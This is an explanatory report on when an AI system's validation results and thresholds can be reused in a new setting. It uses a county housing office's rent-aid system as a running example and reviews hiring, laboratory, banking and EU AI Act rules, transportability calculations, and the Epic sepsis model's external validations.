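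Reiss doubts that researchers can often use this method, because the mechanisms in biology and society are hard to trace even in the setting they can study. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sees a particular difficulty with predicting the effect of something new. Free bed nets treated with insecticide may reduce malaria in one place, but people in another may use them for fishing. Data from a place that has never received nets can't show which will happen there.

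Khosrowi suggests asking people what they would do. A manager who talked to the clerks before buying the system might learn that on busy days they would accept every flag to clear the queue. Khosrowi concedes that people can misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to misreport it, so the manager should ask several clerks about their own habits and their colleagues'. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's account the best available but suggests that some transfers may work without tracing a process.

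Another answer is that the circle is rarely complete. Khosrowi (2021) prefers the word "bind" in a later paper, *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, because local knowledge makes outside evidence redundant by degrees. An assessor can ask how much the conclusion, or the confidence in it, would change without the outside result. If the county has tested only 50 files and the city 5,000, the city's result still adds a lot, provided there is evidence that the two offices' applications are similar.

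Local data can also show that results from elsewhere do not transfer, even when it could never confirm that they do. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (2022) starts with estimates of a treatment's effect from studies without random assignment and compares them with a randomised trial for the groups of patients that both cover. It rejects the estimates that disagree with the trial and uses the rest to estimate the effect for patients whom the trial left out. The county could begin with typed applications from people with one employer, which both offices receive. If the system does much worse on these than the city reported, the manager has no reason to trust the city's figures for harder cases. Even if it does equally well, the manager still won't know how well it handles the harder cases.

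The county could also decide that it doesn't need the transfer. Reiss argues that researchers should start with the claim about the setting they care about and ask what evidence it needs, instead of starting with a study of something else. With a transfer, the outside study may be wrong, and even if it is right, its result may not carry over. In Reiss's example, a result has an 85 per cent chance of carrying over, so the outside study must be about 82 per cent reliable to match a direct study that is only 70 per cent reliable (0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 0.70). Real studies don't have fixed reliabilities like these, but the example shows how much better the outside evidence has to be.

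The circle is a serious problem for toxicologists, who can't run the direct experiment. It matters much less to an office that can test the system on thousands of old applications in its records without affecting any tenant. The general threshold or the city's result still helps the office decide which systems are worth testing.

### Calculating the effect in a new setting

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when a result from one population can be used to calculate the effect in another, a property they call transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they complain that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and their method makes those assumptions explicit.

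The analyst first draws a diagram of what causes what, then marks every part where the two populations might differ. Leaving a part unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in both. Mathematical rules then determine whether the old experiment, combined with observations of the new population, is enough to calculate the effect there. The old experiment doesn't help if every part is marked.

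In their simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the researchers only need to re-weight the Los Angeles results to match New York's age distribution.

The county could use the same calculation for its staff. Suppose the city randomly assigned applications to clerks with or without the system, measured how many they decided correctly, and found that the system helped new clerks but made experienced ones slightly less accurate, perhaps because they trusted it over their own judgement.

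| Clerks | Change in correct decisions (city trial) | Share of applications in the city | Share of applications in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | +12 points | 80% | 30% |
| Experienced | −3 points | 20% | 70% |

The average effect in the city is the effect on each group multiplied by that group's share:

0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × (−3) = 9 points

For the county, the manager keeps the effects and replaces the shares:

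0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (−3) = 1.5 points

Most of the benefit has disappeared, although the system is the same. The only local evidence the manager needed was how many applications each group of clerks handles, which is in the office's records. This also answers the circle, because the manager could not have learned the effect from those records without the city's trial.

The calculation is correct only if the mix of clerks is the only relevant difference between the city and the county. Pearl and Bareinboim show how easy it is to choose the wrong groups. Suppose the city recorded clerks' job grades instead of their experience, and grade has no effect on how well they use the system. The county might have more clerks in high grades because its clerks are more experienced, or because it promotes people sooner. The effect will differ from the city's if the county's clerks are more experienced, but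 if the county only promotes people sooner, the effect will still be 9 points and re-weighting by grade would give the wrong answer. The figures on grades can be identical in both cases, so the manager has to know how the county promotes people.

Khosrowi's earlier paper adds that settings can differ in more than their mix of people. A feature may have more or less influence in one place than in another, or a cause may not operate there at all. If the county's rules are more complicated than the city's, the system might reduce experienced clerks' correct decisions by 8 points instead of 3. The average effect would be 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × (−8), or −2 points, so the county would be better off without the system. Checking whether the effect on each group is the same in both places can lead back to the circle.

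A manager who can't check everything can still calculate a range of possible effects. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) replaces the assumption that settings are alike with limits on how they might differ, then calculates the lowest and highest effects consistent with those limits. It illustrates this with data from several countries, leaving out one country at a time and calculating a range for it from the others.

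In the county's case, suppose the effect on new clerks is reliable but the effect on experienced ones could be 5 points higher or lower than in the city. The average effect is then between −2 and +5 points. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified across the whole range. In this case it would not be, because the system might make decisions worse. But the manager knows that a local test should concentrate on experienced clerks. If the whole range were well above zero, the manager would have a reasonable case for going ahead without a test.

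### Three rules applied to three cases

An organisation could always require local evidence before reusing a threshold, or never require it. It could also decide case by case, using four considerations:

- how serious a mistake would be
- how easily someone could reverse it
- how closely the new setting resembles the old one
- whether the threshold serves as a trigger or a clearance.

The table shows how each rule applies to a state regulator that copies a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from another state, a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, and a firm that uses a chatbot to search its internal documents.

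| Case | Always require local evidence | Never require it | Decide by the four considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator copying 10²⁶ FLOP | Delays the law for a study that could find very little | Works while the threshold only triggers duties for developers | No local study; check what else depends on the number |
| Hospital buying a diagnostic tool | Finds problems before patients are affected | Relies on results from other patients and equipment | Local evidence first |
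| Firm searching its documents | May cost more than the mistakes would | Works until staff use the answers for something important | Start, keep records and test if the use changes |

The regulator has the weakest reason to gather local evidence, because the models are the same in both states, a catastrophe would not stop at the border, and a legislature can amend a reporting duty that turns out to be unnecessary. The regulator should still check whether the original reasons for the threshold apply today, since no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and some have now. It should also check whether it attaches heavier duties to the threshold than the other state did.

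The answer changes if the state's health department later lets hospitals skip a safety review for tools built on models below 10²⁶ FLOP. The department would then be using the threshold to clear tools. To justify that, it would need evidence about the tools' diagnoses, which a local study of training compute could not provide.

For the hospital, Mukundan and colleagues discuss software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in photographs of the eye. A 2016 study found that one such system agreed closely with specialists on existing photographs. This is better evidence than most benchmark scores because the disease has visible signs and specialists provided the comparison. It supports the claim that the system can detect the disease in similar photographs. Deciding which patients to refer in a particular hospital requires more evidence, because the image quality,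 patients and available clinical information may differ from the study's.

A patient whose case is missed could lose their sight, and the hospital would be using the study as a clearance. The hospital should therefore gather evidence first, whatever the law also requires. A small hospital could use another hospital's results if it can show that the two have similar cameras and patients.

Internal search is different because an employee who gets a wrong answer about travel expenses can check the document. A formal trial would probably waste money. The firm should still keep records from the first day, because *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and use may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it at the time. The firm also needs to watch for changes in use. If a law firm's lawyers begin to cite the chatbot's answers in court,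 a wrong answer could damage a client's case, and the hallucinations found in legal research tools become relevant.

One weakness of deciding case by case is that the person who wants the system often also judges how serious a mistake would be. Some organisations try to make this judgement more consistent by scoring the risk. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, gives a base risk of 5.5 to a system that ranks possible sites for a clinical trial. It multiplies this by 1.0 for reversibility, because people can revise or reject the ranking before any site opens. The result is a "Moderate" level of validation, which includes comparing the rankings with past decisions. Scoring makes the judgement easier to question, but the result still depends on how well someone chose the base risk.

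Independent checks are another remedy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding should not transfer automatically to another setting or group of users, but that not every tool needs independent verification. Its two preliminary questions are whether the particular use needs evaluation and, if so, whether an independent body has to do it. Someone other than the buyer should answer both questions before anyone has seen the test results.

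For the housing office, all four considerations support testing first. A wrong refusal could contribute to an eviction, and an appeal may come too late to save the home. The manager doesn't know how closely the county's applications resemble anything in the developer's tests, and the memo uses all three of its grounds as clearances. However, testing would take a caseworker about 50 hours before the office could send its first flag.

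## Existing rules on local evidence in hiring, medicine, banking and EU law

Employers, clinical laboratories and banks have bought tests and models for decades, so their regulators have had to decide when a buyer may rely on the seller's evidence. None of the American rules covers a county's decisions on rent aid, but the manager can learn from them who must prove that a test suits a new setting, how similar that setting must be to the original one, and what a buyer may do without local data.

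### Hiring: borrowing another employer's study

An employer that sets a pass mark on an aptitude test assumes that people who score above it will do the job better. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the employer has to prove this only if the test excludes one group, such as women or Black applicants, much more often than another, which lawyers call disparate or adverse impact. The applicant must first show this impact, usually with statistics (Paretti, 2025, *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination*). The employer must then show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative without that impact that the employer refused to adopt.

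The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued by four federal agencies in 1978, explain how an employer can meet this burden. Under their rule of thumb, a test has adverse impact if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If 60 per cent of white applicants pass a test and 42 per cent of Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the employer should be ready to show that the test is valid. One way is to compare employees' scores with their job performance.

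The employer may borrow such a study from another employer or from the test's publisher if three conditions hold:

- The study clearly shows that the test is valid, which generally requires a statistically significant relationship between scores and job performance.
- People in both jobs perform substantially the same major work behaviours, and an analysis of each job shows this.
- The study examined whether the test was fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant part of the borrower's labour market.

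If an employer cannot feasibly study fairness itself, it may use a borrowed study that did not examine fairness, until evidence of unfairness appears. But it may not rely on a borrowed study if some other factor is likely to affect validity significantly.

Similar job titles aren't enough to justify applying a test's validation results to another job. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the US Supreme Court rejected a paper mill's attempt to use tests for jobs that its validation study had not covered, because nobody had shown that the jobs were alike. By this standard, the county manager couldn't rely on the nearby city's results just because both offices handle rent applications. The manager would have to list what the system does in each office, such as reading payslips and applying income limits, and show that the main tasks match.

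The guidelines also don't let an employer rely on evidence such as a test's reputation, its promotional literature, testimonials or figures on how many others use it. A supplier's claim that forty counties already use its software would therefore be excluded.

A borrowed study doesn't determine the cutoff score. Under the guidelines, employers should normally set cutoffs that are reasonable and consistent with normal expectations of acceptable proficiency in the workforce. The guidelines also warn that evidence supporting a pass/fail test may not support ranking applicants by score. Similarly, evidence that the housing office's system can separate complete applications from incomplete ones would not support using its scores to decide which tenants receive money first.

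An employer without enough evidence that a test is valid may keep using it temporarily if it already has substantial evidence and has a study under way to supply the rest. It may also join a cooperative study with other employers, in which case it needs its own evidence only if something about its situation is likely to change the result. Otherwise it should change the procedure to remove the adverse impact or find another legal justification.

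### The dispute over validity generalisation

The guidelines date from a time when many psychologists believed that a test's validity depended on subtle features of each workplace, because studies of the same test in similar jobs kept giving different results. In 1977 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of these differences were statistical noise, and that employers could often apply evidence of a test's validity from one workplace to another.

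Researchers express validity as a correlation between test scores and job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose a study with unlimited data would find a correlation of 0.20 in every company. Because of chance, a study of 68 employees, a typical size at the time, will usually find a correlation between −0.04 and 0.42. Only about 37 per cent of such studies will find a statistically significant relationship. A company that ran its own study would therefore probably conclude that the test didn't work there, even though it worked equally well everywhere.

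Schmidt and Hunter also corrected for two things that make the measured correlation too low. Supervisors rate performance inconsistently, which hides part of the relationship. And a company that hires only people with high scores can't observe how those with low scores would have done, a problem called range restriction. The first correction divides the observed correlation r by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With r = 0.25 and a reliability of 0.6,

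0.25 ÷ √0.6 = 0.32

The second correction depends on u, the ratio of the spread of scores among applicants to the spread among employees. If scores vary 1.5 times as much among applicants,

(1.5 × 0.32) ÷ √(1 + 0.32² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.46

Such corrections nearly double the figure. In their influential 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51, among the highest of any selection method.

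In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues re-examined these estimates. Many of the original studies had tested current employees who had not been selected with the test, so there was little range restriction to correct. Earlier researchers had nonetheless applied a correction factor from studies of applicants to all of them. When Sackett's team removed the unjustified corrections, the estimate for mental ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. In the example above, this would be like stopping at 0.32. Estimates for most other methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had the highest estimate, 0.42. Other psychologists have since defended some correction for studies of current employees, so the exact figures remain in dispute.

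Sackett and his colleagues' estimates still support using several kinds of test without a new study in each company. They found that researchers had taken a number that was right for one kind of study and wrongly applied it to another. Even after the corrections, validity varied between settings. For structured interviews, it ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.65 across the middle 80 per cent of settings, so an employer who relied on the average could find that interviews worked less well than expected.

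American courts have not fully accepted the approach. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box Co.* (1989), a federal appeals court refused to let an employer defend a test using only generalised evidence, without a study of its own jobs. Some other courts have been more receptive.

A small local test can contradict good outside evidence by chance, so the housing office manager shouldn't reject a system over a few surprising files. The manager should also be cautious about dismissing local results. Schmidt and Hunter could set aside small local studies because they had hundreds of others that compared scores with performance at work. Nothing similar exists for language models that read benefit claims, and suppliers replace the models every few months.

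### What remains of the hiring rules in late 2026

The Trump administration is dismantling the guidelines as part of a wider effort to end disparate impact claims. In September 2025, according to Paretti, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, set out to close almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026), which manages the federal civil service, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Labor Department's version for government contractors ended on 26 October.

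The EEOC's version of the Uniform Guidelines is the one that matters to private employers. It was still in effect on 16 October, when the agency sent a rule rescinding the version's interpretive parts to the White House for review. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC expected to complete the rule in November and have it take effect in January 2027. Employers' current obligations generally continue until the rule is published and takes effect.

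The law behind the guidelines would remain in force after rescission. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that its power to issue binding regulations under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. Applicants could still sue, and a court could still require an employer to show that its test relates to the job. Rescission would remove the EEOC's account of how an employer can do that, including the conditions for relying on a study done elsewhere.

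A Justice Department opinion would go further by treating common selection procedures, such as aptitude tests, as presumptively job-related, so applicants would have to produce evidence against them. A company that bought a test would need no evidence, local or otherwise, until someone successfully challenged it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a law firm's note, reports that former EEOC leaders object to this standard and argue that the opinion ignores Supreme Court precedent. The opinion is the executive branch's legal position, and courts don't have to follow it.

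New York City has a narrower rule that covers when employers can use each other's data. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent bias audit less than a year old. An employer can rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has contributed data from its own use or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, but doesn't have to show that the tool picks good employees.

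### Medicine: the manufacturer's evidence and the hospital's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which often include software that diagnoses or treats disease. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use and, if its technology differs, must be as safe and effective and raise no different questions of safety. This test resembles the EU's comparison with a safe reference model, but it also considers intended use.

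The FDA's decision concerns the product, and a hospital that buys it doesn't have to send the agency results from its own patients. Instead, the agency tries to make the manufacturer's evidence broad enough. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended testing AI devices on data that represent their intended patients. It also lets manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes, including changes that adapt a device to a particular hospital.

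Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, said in 2024 that he did not believe any American health system was capable of validating an AI algorithm in clinical care. If he was right, a rule requiring every hospital to validate its algorithms would mostly produce paperwork.

Federal regulations already require clinical laboratories to gather local evidence on the tests they run on blood and other samples. Before reporting patient results from an unmodified FDA-cleared test, a laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can measure. It must also verify that the manufacturer's reference intervals (the ranges of normal values) suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies the test must establish these figures itself, along with others such as the smallest amount the test can detect.

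Medical laboratories can check a reference interval set elsewhere by testing a small local sample. Under a widely used standard from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, the laboratory tests samples from 20 healthy local people and may adopt the interval if no more than two results fall outside it. Setting a new interval usually takes at least 120 people.

The small sample reliably catches only large mismatches. Reference intervals normally cover 95 per cent of healthy people. A borrowed interval that also covers 95 per cent of healthy local people has a 92 per cent chance of passing, but one that covers only 80 per cent still has a 21 per cent chance. That is reasonable for a check that most laboratories can afford, but anyone copying the method should know how much it can miss.

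The main guidance for hospitals that buy AI tools imposes no equivalent obligation. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published that guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, in 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they are willing to tune or validate it on a sample that represents the deployment. It also recommends local monitoring because tools may not receive consistent outside review in the hospitals that use them.

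The advice is less specific than the laboratory rule. The section on monitoring gives no sample size and no instructions for a hospital whose vendor refuses. It matches the amount of monitoring to the risk, which depends on how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong. Tools that drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than tools that help with paperwork, and a vendor update may call for an unscheduled check.

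*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a summary in a medical journal, condenses part of the advice to "test on local data", which is stronger than asking whether a vendor is willing to do so. The guidance is non-binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals, but Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certification does not validate individual tools. A certified hospital may therefore have good procedures and still use a tool that nobody has tested on its patients.

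### Banking: new guidance in place of the 2011 text

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, often with a cutoff on a credit score, and many buy those models from vendors. Under guidance dating from 2011, American regulators expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product. The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas but leaves banks much more discretion.

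The regulators define model risk as possible financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. They warn that a sound and accurate model can still be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that similar models may present different risks at different banks. Validation generally takes place before a model's first use. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider additional analysis of the new use and review its controls.

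There is no fixed measure of similarity. The bank looks at a model's materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. A bank might therefore lightly check a tool that forecasts branch visitors and thoroughly check one that approves mortgages, even if both use the same statistical method.

The regulators consider the same principles applicable to vendor models, even though vendors often keep their code and data secret. The bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and either its own staff or an outside party can validate it. The bank should then compare the model's output with actual outcomes. If the model predicts that 20 of 1,000 new loans will fail and 45 do, the bank may have to adjust the model or add a correction, whatever accuracy the vendor reported for borrowers elsewhere. The bank should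 also document and justify any changes it makes to customise the model.

Banks may also start using a model before validation is complete, for example because of an urgent business need. They should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned, and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The banking text gives more detail than the other American texts on what to do before the evidence is ready, but it lets the bank decide when its need is urgent.

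The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the regulators state that failing to comply with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices resulting from poor model management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

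The new guidance excludes generative AI because the regulators consider it too new and changeable, so a bank that asked a language model to read loan applications would find no specific advice on validating it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) partly addressed this on 4 November 2026 with a framework for bank examiners, which uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI. OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. This is a useful corrective to the county's memo, which judges risk by the model's size and ability.

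The OCC's framework imposes no new requirements, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive because it refers to what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The rules on bought products may change again, since OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists an 11 September proposal for new guidance on third-party risk.

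### The EU AI Act: data from the specific setting

The AI Act's high-risk rules cover many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 10(4) requires the data sets for these systems to take into account the characteristics of the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is intended to be used. The requirement applies only "to the extent required by the intended purpose", so a system that sorts scanned forms by type might need less local data than one that assesses whether a family is entitled to benefits.

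The system's provider has to meet the requirement. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting. The presumption does not extend to the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy, human oversight and checking the data for bias. A system trained and tested on a municipality's own files could qualify for the presumption and still repeat that municipality's past discrimination.

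Neither article defines how specific a setting must be. A provider that trained a system on benefit claims from Rotterdam might argue that the data reflect Dutch municipalities in general. A small rural municipality could reply that its applicants have different jobs and its staff keep different records. The words "behavioural" and "functional" suggest that shared nationality isn't enough, but until regulators or courts decide a case, the provider has to explain which differences matter for the intended purpose.

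Suppliers that build on a general model may not benefit from Article 42(1), which presumes that a system complies with Article 10(4) if it was trained and tested on suitable data. A supplier that only writes instructions for a general model has not trained it on municipal files, so on a literal reading, local testing alone would not be enough. The supplier could still show directly that it complies with Article 10(4). For systems developed without training, the Act applies the data requirements only to the test data. It is unclear how regulators will treat a supplier that did no training but uses a model that somebody else trained.

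As the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system, the municipality must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the input, make sure the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it adapts a general system that is not high-risk to a high-risk purpose, such as judging benefit claims, it becomes the provider. It must then show that the data suit the setting, and can't pass that duty to the company whose model it uses.

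Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. Article 27 lets them rely on an earlier assessment in "similar cases", including one by the provider, but they must update it if the relevant facts change. The Act therefore expressly permits them to transfer evidence, though it does not define similarity here either.

The rules apply from December 2027 in areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's amending proposal of November 2025 left the wording of Articles 10(4) and 42(1) unchanged. A Dutch municipality that signs a contract in December 2026 can't yet invoke either provision against its supplier, but it can write the same requirement into the contract.

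### The rules compared

| Field | Who must show what | What counts as similar enough | Without local data | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, Uniform Guidelines | An employer whose test has adverse impact shows that it relates to the job | Substantially the same major work behaviours, and no other factor likely to change validity | Temporary use with substantial evidence and a study under way; otherwise change the procedure | Rescission pending for private employers; Title VII unchanged |
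| Hiring, New York City | An employer has a recent independent bias audit of its automated tool | The same tool; other employers' data if the employer has added its own or is a new user | Other employers' data or test data | Binding; enforced since July 2023 |
| Clinical laboratories | The laboratory matches the manufacturer's performance figures | Normal ranges that suit its own patients | No patient results until it has checked | Binding |
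| Hospitals buying AI tools | The hospital asks the vendor for evidence and monitors the tool | A sample that represents the deployment | No fixed consequence | Voluntary |
| Banks | The bank validates its models, including bought ones | No fixed test; possible extra analysis for a new use | Temporary use with limits or closer monitoring | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI |
| EU high-risk systems | The provider shows that the data suit the setting | Data reflecting the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting | No presumption; the provider must show compliance another way | Applies from December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |

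## Testing locally and setting the local cutoff

Apart from the laboratory standard with its 20 samples, these rules give few instructions for running a local test. The housing office could do it in five steps:

1. Name the decision the system will affect and the error that matters most.
2. Run the system on the office's own cases without acting on its output.
3. Compare the output with a trusted reference, meaning the best available answer for each case.
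4. Check the results separately for different groups of applicants and types of file.
5. Keep the supplier's cutoff, move it, or reject the system for this use.

The manager should write down the limits for the last step before seeing any results. Much of the evidence on how to carry out these steps comes from one hospital alert that researchers have tested in many places.

### The Epic sepsis alert

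Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a cutoff the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, a base rate of 7 per cent. With a cutoff of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was 33 per cent. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who got no alert, was 83 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the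 alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The hospital's cutoff was within the range Epic suggested, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short*.

A different cutoff would not have solved the problem, because the model ranked patients poorly. The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the cutoff, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Doctors would also have learned little from the alerts, because only 183 of the sepsis patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time.

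Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered its billing-code definition too imprecise to be useful to patients.

Later studies of the original model found that its performance depended on the hospital. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of only 14.7 per cent in two county emergency departments. A review that pooled outside tests of Epic's tools put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65.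 Epic replied that most of those tests covered its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

In 2022 Epic released a revised sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. It outperformed the original in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. However, the systems needed very different cutoffs to catch 60 per cent of cases.

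| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it did with 14. The two systems have similar base rates, so the base rate alone can't explain the difference. The researchers think the model more easily detects infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and Michigan treats more complicated cases.

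The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. They made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert could catch only about 42 per cent of all cases. An office that excludes unreadable scans from its test would overstate its results in the same way.

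### Naming the decision and the error

The county's system can flag an eligible tenant, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag an ineligible application, which is a miss. If a flag only sends the file to a caseworker, a false alarm takes up a little staff time and a miss costs the county money. If a flag triggers a refusal letter, a tenant could lose their home because of a false alarm. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally. When 1 per cent of applications are ineligible, a system that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time but misses every ineligible application.

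The manager should set a limit for each type of error in advance. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department alert whose developers aimed to catch 80 per cent of cases with a false alarm rate of about 7.2 per cent. An earlier version had produced so many false alarms that clinicians lost interest. The cutoff they chose met the false alarm goal but caught only 76 per cent of cases. Because they had set both goals beforehand, readers can see how much detection they gave up to limit false alarms.

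The manager should also count both the flags and the tenants who receive them, because the rate of false alerts can depend on which is counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's revised model on 31,951 stays in a group of Boston-area hospitals, using the cutoff of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. There were six false alerts for every true one when they judged each patient by a single highest score, and 24 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience. The county's system could show a similar difference because it rereads a file whenever a document arrives.

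### Running the system without acting on it

Medical researchers call this kind of test a silent trial. The system runs on live cases in its intended setting, but staff don't see the output and it doesn't affect care. A recent review found 75 such trials of medical AI in 16 countries, according to *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for running them in pathology departments.

The office can start by testing on old files, which costs less, but the results can be misleading. A closed file contains documents the tenant sent weeks after applying, which the system wouldn't have when judging the application. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside hospital records, warns of a similar error, in which researchers select test cases using information that wasn't available when the model had to make its prediction. A silent trial exposes this mistake and also shows whether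 the data feeds work.

The same method works for a language model that answers questions. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital had to make their decisions about patients awaiting surgery in the usual way before they could question the chatbot and record whether its answers matched their decisions.

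The order matters because people who have seen the output may change their decisions to match it. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems after the alerts had gone live, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and cultures, which an alert could have prompted. If the county's clerks see a flag before they decide, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the flag was right.

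A silent trial can't show how staff will use the system. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathologists, says it also can't directly establish any saving in workload or reporting time. The office also needs a supervised trial with clerks, since people often get less out of a model than its own scores suggest. The office will have to design both trials largely by itself. Even in healthcare, there is no formal guidance for silent trials and methods vary widely, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

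### Choosing a reference

The office could test the system against its past decisions, but some of those were wrong. When experts disagree, the pathology guide suggests using a consensus of experts, additional tests or patients' later outcomes. The office could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide each case independently, without seeing the system's output, and a third to settle disagreements. Appeal results are also useful, but only some tenants appeal.

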